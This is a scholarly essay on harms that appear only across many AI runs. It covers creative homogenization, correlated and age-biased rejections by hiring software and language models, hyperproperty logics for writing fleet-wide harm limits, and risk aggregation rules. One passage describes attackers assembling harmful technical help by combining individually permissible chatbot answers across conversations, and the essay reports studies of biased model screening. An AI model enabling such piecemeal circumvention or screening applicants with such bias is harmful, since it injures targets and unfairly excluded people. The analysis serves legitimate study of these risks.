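When many people take ideas from one model, each may do better work while their work as a whole becomes more uniform. Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the experiment that most later studies build on, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly assigned them to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%.

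Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They scored how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. Among people who wrote alone, scores spanned 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Later papers sometimes misreport the first figure as a 10.7% rise in similarity. The average score was already about 90, so the rise was about 1%. Comparing the increase with the range is fairer, because scores cluster near the top of the scale even without AI, but the effect is modest by either measure.

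Nobody could have seen this effect in a single transcript, because each writer asked for an idea, received a reasonable one and wrote a story that readers liked better. Doshi and Hauser found it only because they randomly assigned some writers to work without AI and compared whole sets of stories.

Later work mostly agrees that AI reduces the diversity of ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates the effect of working with AI on diversity at −0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40), which is large but based on only six measurements. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 in five datasets, and the AI ideas were less diverse in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. In a toy-design task described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*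 (2025), only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones.

The loss of diversity varies widely in size, which suggests that it depends heavily on the task and on how people use the model. Ideas taken straight from a model are also weaker evidence about users than their finished work, since people can edit or ignore the model's ideas. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), writers moved away from the model's first suggestions as they kept working with it, and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

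Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, argue that uniform prompting causes the homogenization. Doshi and Hauser gave writers ideas that GPT-4 had produced from much the same instructions. Wan and Kalman instead had GPT-4o invent plots in the voices of ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes, and offered writers a random selection. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83, compared with 91 for plots from the original kind of prompt. In the 97 stories people wrote, access to AI caused no detectable loss of diversity.

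Wan and Kalman's null result comes from only 97 stories, and they acknowledge that their study was underpowered, but their findings probably do differ from Doshi and Hauser's. They estimated that similarity fell by 0.49 points for writers with one plot. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly −1.4 to +0.5, which excludes the rise of 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. However, the model and the participants changed along with the prompts. One of Wan and Kalman's analyses found that access to one plot increased diversity, but a more conservative analysis of the same stories did not confirm it.

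If the remedy works, it would be easy to apply, because a developer could vary the instructions between users without training a new model. Switching to another company's model may help less. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 converged on similar answers to the same creative task.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that diversity declined as more of a population adopted the same AI agent, even though individual quality improved and the work took less effort. More varied agents preserved more diversity. One would expect this pattern from a harm that exists only in the set of outputs as a whole, because the thousandth user's story may be as good as the first user's but adds less that is new.

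In these studies, many people did the same task, which makes their work easy to compare but also more alike than books or advertisements usually are, so the results don't show how much narrower published writing has become. A narrower range of stories also injures nobody in particular, so whether to count it in the same total as financial losses or suicides is a separate question.

### Applicants whom every system rejects

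When hiring systems share errors, they harm particular people, even if no single decision looks wrong. In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues showed that machine-learning systems built from shared components can fail the same people. In 2023, Toups and colleagues reported a similar pattern in deployed systems. Neither paper was about language models in hiring.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The software is not a language model. The records cover 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended against 41.8% of applications, and those applications were very probably rejected before any human looked at them.

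Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, which gives a better baseline, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted, however many positions they applied to.

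This happened partly because employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant could receive the same score from two companies. Applicants could also play the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session could affect a person's applications for most of a year.

But good recruiters who never spoke to each other would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so shared rejections can exceed the level expected from independent decisions even without a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability to account for this. Instead, they compared their data with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may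 therefore be distinctive of a centralised vendor. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing. That removes differences in applicants' quality, the main legitimate reason for employers to agree. A better comparison group would be the same real applicants, assessed by unrelated vendors.

A simulation in the same paper also gives some reason for less concern. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received recommendations from at least 52. But people can't apply everywhere. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions somewhat related to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

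The pymetrics data also show that combining results across positions can hide harm in individual ones. Under US guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate can prompt an investigation. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. But the rate for Black applicants fell below the threshold in 10.6% of positions, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

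### Language models as recruiters

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job, the same problem as in the pymetrics study.

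Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models a job vacancy and two invented candidates in each of 760 cases, and asked which candidate to interview. To separate bias from merit, they then changed only the name and graduation date of one candidate, suggesting a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model rejected half the candidates, ten independent models would exclude about 1% of candidates, and ten that always agreed would exclude 50%.

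The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 17.3% for the same models after post-training, the stage that turns them into useful assistants. Most of the increase had nothing to do with demographics. The post-trained models paid more attention to qualifications, so they agreed more often on which candidates to favour. But they excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, and this gap can't reflect merit because the qualifications were identical. Someone reading one transcript would see a plausible choice between two people. Detecting the age bias required comparing altered copies of the same candidate, and detecting the exclusion required the decisions of all ten models.

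These are small models choosing between short synthetic profiles, so the rates may not carry over to real recruitment. How an employer uses a model also matters. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when models could decline to choose between candidates, their errors coincided less often than expected by chance. When they had to choose, the errors of the best models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, coincided more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Employers might therefore avoid some shared errors by letting the model pass unclear cases to a person.

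There is also an objection to counting exclusions at all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if each firm hires its favourite among the candidates still available, a shared algorithm may leave just as many people without jobs as a variety of algorithms would. With 60 applicants and 30 vacancies, 30 people go without either way. When Kim and colleagues simulated such a market, those who found jobs were happiest when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. The firms did worse, since they hired fewer of the best candidates.

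I think this objection refutes the claim that shared models must increase unemployment. It is less persuasive where the number of places isn't fixed, as with loans, because a lender can approve everyone who qualifies. It also leaves open who should go without a job. If a shared model unfairly scores older people lower, they are at a disadvantage at every firm that uses it, whereas if firms used different algorithms, some might not have that bias.

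An employer can audit its own decisions for age bias, but it can't see that an applicant it rejected has also been rejected by nine others. Bommasani and colleagues could see this only because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID across all 156 employers.

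## How can a limit on many runs be written as a formal property?

A limit on harm that shows up only across many runs must refer to all those runs together, and be precise enough that two auditors with the same records would agree on whether a system meets it. The theory of hyperproperties provides the definitions needed to write such a limit. It also shows which limits an auditor could prove a system had broken, and how many runs the proof would need.

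### Acceptable traces and acceptable systems

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set T of all traces it could produce. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are acceptable (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, and a system meets it if T ∈ H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the collection of all subsets of P, but some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property.

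Contracts for online services often limit the mean response time, and the limit can apply to each run or to all runs together. Suppose a service has 100 runs with the same number of requests in each. The mean response time is 0.5 seconds in 99 of them and 5 seconds in the last. The slow run breaks a limit of 1 second on each run, but the mean over all runs is 0.545 seconds, so the system meets a limit of 1 second on all runs together. Under this second limit, nobody can judge the slow run alone, because whether it is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. A limit on average harm per conversation has the same form as this second limit.

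### A secret split across runs

Secret sharing is the other key example. A program splits a secret into k shares so that all k together reveal it and any smaller number reveals nothing. To split a one-digit code into three shares, the program can pick two digits at random and choose the third so that the sum of all three ends in the code. Any two shares are compatible with all ten possible codes.

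Suppose a system may output one share of a secret each time it runs. Clarkson and Schneider define a policy, SecS_k, that forbids the system from outputting all k shares across all of its executions. One share reveals nothing about the secret, so an auditor who reads the traces one by one will find no violation. But someone who collects a different share from each of k runs can reconstruct the secret.

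This is the basic example of harmless runs combining to cause harm. Großmann's hacking group is in much the same position as someone collecting the shares, since it may be able to break in once it combines several permissible answers. Unlike a single share, though, a piece of technical advice usually helps a little by itself, and an expert needs fewer pieces than a novice. The policy is therefore much harder to write for a chatbot, because the number k depends on the attacker instead of being set by the secret-sharing scheme.

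The policy is also strict, because it covers everything the system could output to anyone in any execution. A system that would give one share to Alice and the other to Bob breaks SecS_2 even if Alice and Bob never meet. This strictness is sensible for a cryptographic key, since the designer can't know who will collude. For ordinary technical knowledge, the policy would require a chatbot to withhold at least one piece of every dangerous combination from everyone.

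### What a finite number of runs can prove

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in a trace, and nothing later can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea from one trace to several. They imagine an observer who watches a system run and may restart it at any time, so at any moment the observer has seen a finite set M of finite traces. M is a witness against a hyperproperty if every system that could have produced M violates the hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if every system that violates it can produce such a witness.

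SecS_k is hypersafety, because k traces that contain the k shares are a witness. No further run can make the shares secret again.

A liveness hyperproperty, or hyperliveness, is one that no observation can refute. Some system that meets the requirement could have produced any finite set of traces the observer has seen. The limit on mean response time is a liveness hyperproperty because, however slow the responses so far, the system might have another run with enough quick ones to bring the mean below the limit.

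The same applies to average harm. If each of a chatbot's first 100 conversations costs somebody $10, the average is $10. After another 900 harmless conversations the average is $1, although the $1,000 is still lost. An operator accused of exceeding a limit of $1 per conversation could always reply that future harmless conversations will bring the average down. The reply fails if the limit applies to a fixed number of episodes N. A mean of at most μ over exactly N episodes is the same as a total of at most Nμ, so an auditor can prove a breach as soon as the total exceeds Nμ.

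A cap on the total needs no such repair when harms are non-negative. Once some finite set of traces adds up to more than B, neither longer runs nor additional ones can reduce the sum. The cap is therefore hypersafety. (As with a cap within one episode, this holds for gross harm but not for harm net of later refunds.)

Clarkson and Schneider find the same split in limits on leaked information. A limit on the number of bits a program leaks over a series of runs is hypersafety, but a requirement on the rate at which it can leak is hyperliveness, because later behaviour can change the rate to any value.

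A mean is still useful, because an operator can estimate it and a court can accept the estimate. But the estimate relies on the assumption that future or unseen runs resemble the recorded ones, and a witness doesn't need that assumption. A cap on the total also has a weakness, because a chatbot that never answers meets any cap. Contracts will often need both a limit on the mean and a cap on the total. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is such a combination, the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

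### A good average can disappear when behaviours do

Engineers often develop a program by starting from a loose specification and removing options until only one way of behaving remains. This cannot break a trace property, because if every trace in a set is acceptable, every trace in any subset is too.

Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can violate a hyperproperty that the system satisfied before. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 learns nothing for certain, because the system could have output 1 whatever the secret was. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret, even though each remaining behaviour was allowed before.

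Averages can fail in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment far more often when people asked Claude about relationships than about software. Suppose a developer certifies that moderate or severe cases make up at most 3% of all conversations, and another company then uses the model only for relationship advice. The company has added no new behaviour, but the rate rises to the roughly 8% typical of relationship advice because the coding conversations that lowered the average are gone.

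A cap on the total does not have this problem, because removing runs can only lower a sum of non-negative harms. More generally, a system that meets a safety hyperproperty still meets it when some of its traces are removed (Clarkson and Schneider, Theorem 1).

### How many runs does a proof of breach need?

A safety hyperproperty is k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k traces. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. For a cap B on total harm, the k required depends on how large and how small the harm in one run can be.

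If no run does more than ε harm, then k runs do at most kε harm in total, so they are enough to prove a breach only if kε > B. Every witness therefore contains more than B/ε traces.

Suppose also that every harmful run does at least δ harm. Write ⌊B/δ⌋ for B/δ rounded down to a whole number. Since ⌊B/δ⌋ + 1 is greater than B/δ, that many harmful runs do more than B harm in total. If a system breaks the cap and has at least that many harmful runs, any ⌊B/δ⌋ + 1 of them are a witness. If it has fewer, all its harmful runs together are a witness. So a witness never needs more than ⌊B/δ⌋ + 1 traces.

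The company with fifty purchasing agents had a budget of $250,000 and a cap of $50,000 per order. If the smallest possible order is $1,000, then in thousands of dollars B = 250, ε = 50 and δ = 1. Every witness has more than 250/50 = 5 traces, so at least 6, and 250/1 + 1 = 251 traces are always enough. Neither bound can be improved. Six orders at the cap total $300,000, which is enough to prove a breach. If the agents instead place 251 orders of $1,000, the total is $251,000, but any 250 of those orders total exactly $250,000, which is within the budget, so the auditor needs all 251 to prove the breach.

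Lowering the cap on harm per episode makes a breach of the total limit harder to prove. If a chatbot can cause at most one cent of loss per conversation and the total budget is $1 million, a witness to a breach must contain more than 100 million conversations. An auditor who can read only a sample will never have enough of them to prove the breach.

If there is no smallest harm δ, no fixed number of traces is always enough to show a breach. For any k of at least B/ε, let k + 1 runs each do harm B/k. Their total is B + B/k, which breaks the cap, but any k of them total exactly B, which the cap allows. The cap is still hypersafety, because each breach has a finite witness, but it is not k-safety for any k. Clarkson and Schneider have a similar example, a policy that forbids a system from revealing all the shares of a secret, however many shares there are. For money this difficulty is mostly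 theoretical, because losses come in whole cents. For a slightly distorted belief or a slightly narrower range of stories, somebody has to decide the smallest harm worth counting.

### Runs that repeat

A set contains each of its members once, so if two customers have identical conversations and each loses $40, the set of traces contains only one conversation and one $40 loss.

The formula for mean response time in Clarkson and Schneider has the same feature. It collects the response times from all traces in one set, which counts repeated values only once, and takes the mean. Suppose a service answers a million requests in 0.1 seconds each and one request in 2.5 seconds. The set is {0.1, 2.5} and its mean is 1.3 seconds, which breaks a limit of 1 second, although the average wait is about 0.1 seconds. This doesn't affect the paper's argument, which is about classes of policy, but an operator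 who implemented the formula literally would get wrong answers.

An operator can restore the repetitions by putting an identifier, such as a session number, in every trace, so that no two traces are equal. The witness argument above also needs identifiers, because without them a short trace might be the beginning of a longer one, and a single run could then account for two of the traces in a witness. A multiset, which records how many times each member occurs, also works for adding up a finished log. For questions about future use, it is more natural to weight each trace by how often it is expected to occur, which makes the sum an expected value.

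Even with identifiers, a sum over T adds up outcomes that exclude each other. T contains every run that the system could have, so if session 17 could go well or badly, both versions are in T. The sum is therefore not the total harm of any possible history, which is what the cap should limit. Either T has to be the log of what actually happened, or the model has to keep alternative histories separate.

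### The whole fleet as one system

One can treat the whole fleet as a single system. Each possible history of the fleet is then one trace, which records the events of all sessions in the order they happen. Each state in the trace includes the running total of harm. The limit requires this total to be at most B in every state of every trace. This is an ordinary safety property, and one trace up to the first state where the total exceeds B proves a violation.

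Clarkson and Schneider use this construction to measure how much information a program leaks when an attacker runs it repeatedly. They write the whole series of runs as one trace of alternating inputs and outputs and add up the leakage. They point out that separate traces for separate runs would lose the order in which the attacker chose the inputs.

Whether total harm is a hyperproperty therefore depends on where a trace ends, just as the scope of a per-episode guarantee depends on where the episode ends. If a single trace covers every session, ordinary safety theory can handle a limit on the total, but nobody can establish that limit by inspecting sessions one at a time. Building such a trace requires collecting events from every session and putting them in order. A company can do this for its own fifty agents, but it is much harder when the sessions belong to different companies or when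 users have been promised that nobody will read their sessions.

For several deployments, Clarkson and Schneider suggest combining the systems into a product, where each state is a list of states, one from each system. A policy on the group then becomes a hyperproperty of the product. Their example is a diversity policy, which requires several systems to do the same job with different implementations. A regulator worried about employers sharing a hiring model might set a similar requirement.

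The product pairs every trace of one system with every trace of the other, so it includes a trace in which the first employer rejects Ana while the second rejects Ben. A rule about people whom every employer rejects must therefore pick out the combinations that concern the same applicant. Even then, the product shows only which traces are possible, not how likely they are. Twenty hiring systems could all reject the same qualified person whether they err independently or share a model, so telling these cases apart requires probabilities.

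### Checking k runs with k copies

A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model to decide whether the model meets a property. Most model checkers handle trace properties. They can also handle k-safety, because Clarkson and Schneider's Theorem 2 states that every k-safety hyperproperty of a system S has a corresponding safety property, such that S meets the hyperproperty exactly when k copies of S running side by side meet the safety property.

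The proof constructs that property by taking every possible witness of up to k traces and writing each one as a single trace whose states are lists of k states. The property forbids any trace of the combined system, made of k copies of the original, from beginning with one of these witnesses. Computer scientists call this copying self-composition. For example, one can check that a program doesn't leak a secret by running it twice with the same public inputs and different secrets, and checking that the public outputs match.

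The number of states grows exponentially with k. If one purchasing agent has 10 states, six copies have a million combinations and 251 copies have 10^251. Because the copies are identical, a checker could record only how many are in each state. That leaves about 1.3 × 10^16 combinations for 251 copies, which is far fewer but still hard to check.

Using self-composition for totals has a more basic problem. The copies run independently, so they could all place the largest possible order at once. The check will therefore find that 251 agents stay within the budget only if 251 times that order does. This is the bound Nε again, which can be found with one multiplication. To get a better answer, an engineer has to model whatever connects the runs, such as a shared account that blocks further orders, and the fleet is then again one system with one long trace.

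Self-composition is more useful for properties that compare runs. Bone and colleagues tested recruiting models by changing only a candidate's name and graduation date. The corresponding property requires any two runs on candidates with the same qualifications to end in the same decision. Two traces with the same qualifications but different decisions are enough to refute it.

### HyperLTL and its fixed number of traces

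To give a requirement to a tool, someone has to write it in a formal language. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a single trace with operators such as G ("at every step") and F ("at some step"). Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it to HyperLTL, in which a formula begins with quantifiers over traces. ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "for some trace π". If q stands for a candidate's qualification and d for a decision to interview, the requirement on recruiting models is

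∀π ∀π′. G(q_π ↔ q_π′) → G(d_π ↔ d_π′).

Two traces that agree on q at every step must also agree on d at every step. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so even an unbiased model could break this rule by chance, which makes the logic better suited to deterministic software.

Each formula has a fixed number of trace variables. To state that at most five orders reach the $50,000 cap, one writes that no six different traces all reach it. Different variables can refer to the same trace, so the formula must also require the traces in each of the 15 pairs to differ. The 251-trace witness would need 251 quantifiers and 31,375 such pairs. If the company raises its budget, someone must write a new formula. The same restriction applies when HyperLTL guides training. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used HyperLTL to train small teams of learning agents, such as a firefighting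 drone and a medical drone that must stay within reach of each other, and gave each agent its own trace variable.

HyperLTL also has no arithmetic, since its basic statements are either true or false. The more specialised tool in *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (2025) can add. It checks Petri nets (models in which tokens move between places), and its formulas can compare a weighted sum of token counts from several traces with a number. If each token stands for a thousand dollars, the budget for six orders can be written as a single inequality, but the formula still fixes the number of traces. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) studies a logic that quantifies over whole sets of traces, whose size the formula needn't state. This makes checking harder, and the paper cites only a partial algorithm, based on approximations, for one fragment of the logic.

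The difficulty of checking a HyperLTL formula depends mainly on how it mixes its quantifiers. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reports that a fixed formula with only "for all" quantifiers needs memory that grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" can increase the memory needed exponentially. Most limits on harm need only "for all" quantifiers, because they forbid combinations of runs, so the main obstacle is the number of copies.

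Clarkson and colleagues described their first algorithm as impractical for real programs. The tools have improved a lot since, but the models are still small. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, checked whether a system for reviewing conference papers leaks confidential reviews, with up to three reviewers and three articles. Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, compared a new checker with existing ones on 120 benchmarks and found it faster than earlier tools of its type, in some cases by orders of magnitude. One benchmark program compares a number with a secret three-bit PIN. Ordinary enumeration produces 9,342 states for this program, and the new tool reduces them to 731.

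A large language model has no description of this size, but an engineer could use such tools on the conventional software around it, such as the code that approves orders or decides which files an agent may open.

### Counting traces instead of copying them

Copying is wasteful when the requirement only limits how many traces do something. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, added a counting operator to HyperLTL. The formula #σ : A. ψ ≤ n means that at most n traces satisfy ψ, where two traces count separately only if they differ in the features listed in A. They prove that the same requirement in plain HyperLTL takes n + 1 "for all" quantifiers, in addition to any others in the formula. This matches the witness size above. If each failure counts as 1 and the budget is n, then δ = 1 and B = n, so n + 1 traces prove a breach.

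With copies, the running time is exponential in n. The new algorithm needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of n, because it keeps a counter instead of n + 1 traces. For example, a counter up to a million takes 20 bits. In the worst case, the algorithm also needs memory polynomial in the size of the system.

Finkbeiner and colleagues designed this for information leaks. If a program with fixed public input can produce at most 2^c different outputs, an observer learns at most c bits about the secret. The count fits harm in use less well, because it covers the different ways a system could fail rather than the number of failures in a year. A service that might fail on its first day, its second or any later one has infinitely many failing traces, so it breaks every finite limit on their number, however rarely it fails. Conversely, a program with a single faulty trace meets a limit of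 one even if millions of users run into that fault every day.

Sahai, Subramanyan and Sinha (2020) report in *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* that the prototype by Finkbeiner and colleagues ran out of time on an 8-bit leakage limit for an 8-bit password. They also wanted bounds that contain a variable, such as 2^n for a password of any length n, which no fixed number of copies can express. In their method, the user supplies a formula whose solutions correspond to traces of the system. The tool checks that different solutions give different traces, which involves only two or three traces at a time. It then uses rules from combinatorics to bound the number of solutions.

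Sahai and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle. Peggy wants to convince Victor, who is colour-blind, that two hats have different colours. Victor hides the hats, secretly decides whether to swap them, shows one and asks Peggy whether he swapped. If the hats are the same colour, she can only guess. The paper gives a single proof for any number of rounds R. It shows that for every trace in which she guesses correctly in all R rounds, at least 2^R − 1 other traces have the same questions and end with Victor catching her. Since all her sequences of guesses are equally likely, she succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2^R, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

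A growing fleet would need a limit that holds for every R, with N in place of R. But the step from counting to probability works only because the traces are equally likely. Conversations with a chatbot are not equally likely, so counting the harmful ones among all possible conversations doesn't estimate how often harm occurs.

### Counting the members of a fleet

Some logics for robot teams count the robots themselves. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, write [φ, m] for the statement that at least m robots satisfy φ. They give each robot its own number, so two robots on identical paths count as two. The negation of [φ, m + 1] means that at most m robots satisfy φ. A planner can use this to limit the number of rescue vehicles in an unsafe area.

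The position of the temporal operator determines whether the limit applies at each step or across all steps. For the purchasing agents, G ¬[order, 6] means that at most five agents place an order at any one step. All fifty can still buy in a day, in ten groups of five, and spend $2.5 million. The formula ¬[F order, 6] means that at most five agents ever order, which keeps the total within $250,000 if each agent orders only once. If agents can order repeatedly, neither formula caps the spending, because both limit the number of agents who order and not the amount they spend.

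Sahin and colleagues use their formulas to plan rather than to check a finished system. An optimisation program computes a path for each robot so that the team as a whole satisfies the formula. When the robots are identical and the inner statement φ contains no temporal operators, a faster method can handle hundreds of them. The purchasing rule can take this simpler form if each agent's state records whether it has ever ordered. They also show how to compute plans that still work when robots are delayed, as long as no robot falls more than a fixed number of steps behind another. These methods assume that a controller can choose every move of every robot, which is reasonable for a warehouse vehicle but not for an agent that writes its own plans.

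### Averages that a computer can and cannot calculate

The logics described so far give a yes-or-no answer. *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) defines automata that assign a number to a whole system. As the automaton reads a trace, it gives each step a weight, which could be a harm score. It then combines the weights into one value for the trace, for example their maximum, their long-run average or a discounted sum, in which later harm counts for less. If the automaton's rules allow several scorings of the same trace, it combines those too. Finally, it combines the values of all traces into one number for the system.

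One can think of the different scorings as the grades that a panel of graders might give the same conversation. An operator might want the average grade or the harshest one, and then the average over all conversations or the worst conversation. For the average over conversations, Henzinger and colleagues assume that a finite-state Markov chain generates them, meaning that the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. The difficulty of computing the result depends strongly on the combination:

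| Grade for each conversation | Result for the system | Maximum weight | Long-run average | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Harshest | Worst | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Harshest | Average | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |
| Average | Worst | undecidable | undecidable | open |

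"Polynomial time" means the computation stays manageable as the model grows. "PSPACE-complete" means an algorithm exists, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time. "Undecidable" means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The open entries are those Henzinger and colleagues left unresolved.

An operator who averages throughout, or who takes the worst case throughout, can therefore evaluate the limit in polynomial time. Mixed rules can be much harder to evaluate. For example, "take the harshest grade for each conversation, then average over all users" is a natural way to be cautious, but with long-run averages no program can evaluate it for every model. This problem disappears if the scoring rules give each conversation exactly one grade, because the average and the harshest grade are then the same, and every row of the table reduces to one of the polynomial cases.

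Henzinger and colleagues note that their automata can't express limits on the number of traces, and that the counting logics can express these limits but not averages. Their automata also can't express variance, because variance combines several expectations. Such an automaton would compute the same expected harm per episode whether a fleet's episodes fail independently or all together.

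## Which total should be limited?

An aggregation rule combines many individual harms into one number, for example by adding or averaging them. Somebody has to choose a rule before setting a limit, and two sensible rules can rank the safety of the same two fleets differently.

### Six rules and two fleets

Suppose two companies run purchasing agents for ten days. Fleet A places 100,000 orders a day and, because of a rounding error, underpays the same supplier by ten cents on every order. Fleet B places 40,000 orders a day and does no harm for the first eight days. Then a fault costs its 40 suppliers a total of $20,000 on day 9 and $60,000 on day 10, with each day's loss split equally among them.

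| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on each of days 1–8 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Harm on day 9 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm on day 10 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Orders over ten days | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Suppliers who lose money | 1 | 40 |

Value-at-risk, a measure from banking, is the smallest amount that harm has at least a stated probability of staying within. If the ten days are equally likely, value-at-risk at 80% is the harm on the third-worst day. Expected shortfall at 80% is the average harm over the worst fifth of days, which here are the worst two.

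| Rule | Fleet A | Fleet B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $100,000 | $80,000 | B |
| Average per order | $0.10 | $0.20 | A |
| Maximum (worst day) | $10,000 | $60,000 | A |
| Value-at-risk at 80% | $10,000 | $0 | B |
| Expected shortfall at 80% | $10,000 | $40,000 | A |
| Largest loss to one supplier | $100,000 | $2,000 | B |

Extra harmless orders would lower Fleet A's average without repaying the supplier. The maximum depends only on the worst day, so Fleet B could have ten $60,000 days without raising it. Value-at-risk ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. If day 10 had cost $60 million, Fleet B's value-at-risk at 80% would still be zero, while its expected shortfall would rise to about $30 million. The chosen level also matters. At 90%, Fleet B's value-at-risk is $20,000, which makes Fleet A look better.

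Only the last rule shows that a single supplier bears all of Fleet A's harm. An operator can apply the same kind of cap to groups. A limit on total exclusions would not have detected the age bias that Bone and colleagues found in recruiting models. But a group cap protects only the groups listed in it.

### Merging fleets

A risk measure is subadditive if the combined risk of two fleets is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. A regulator who limits each fleet separately needs this property, since otherwise the combined risk can exceed the sum of the limits. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen et al., 1999) makes subadditivity one of four requirements for a sound measure and shows that value-at-risk can violate it.

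Suppose each of two deployments has an independent 4% chance of losing $1 million in a month and otherwise loses nothing. Each deployment's value-at-risk at 95% is zero, because it has a 96% chance of no loss. But the chance that at least one loses money is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so their combined value-at-risk is $1 million.

An operator could exploit this by reporting each deployment in a fleet separately. Twenty such deployments have a combined value-at-risk of $2 million, but each report would show a value-at-risk of zero. Value-at-risk can also fall when deployments share a cause of failure. If the two deployments always fail together, the chance of a loss stays at 4% and their combined value-at-risk returns to zero, even though any loss would now be $2 million.

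Expected shortfall, the measure in Nagaraj and Lee's theorem about fleets that share a model, is subadditive. Each deployment's expected shortfall at 95% is $800,000, because it loses $1 million in four-fifths of its worst 5% of months. The two deployments together have an expected shortfall of $1.03 million if they fail independently and $1.6 million if they always fail together, so the measure is higher when failures share a cause. However, it depends on the size of rare losses, for which an operator has the least data, and in the ten-day example it is calculated from two days.

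### Do small harms to many people add up?

A sum treats one cent lost by each of a million people as equal to $10,000 lost by one person. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is right.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

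A company that runs a whole fleet resembles the first kind of torturer, because it controls every turn of the switch. It can hardly excuse the total by pointing out that each episode was harmless. Parfit's principle matters more when the episodes belong to different companies, as when twenty employers each reject the same applicant.

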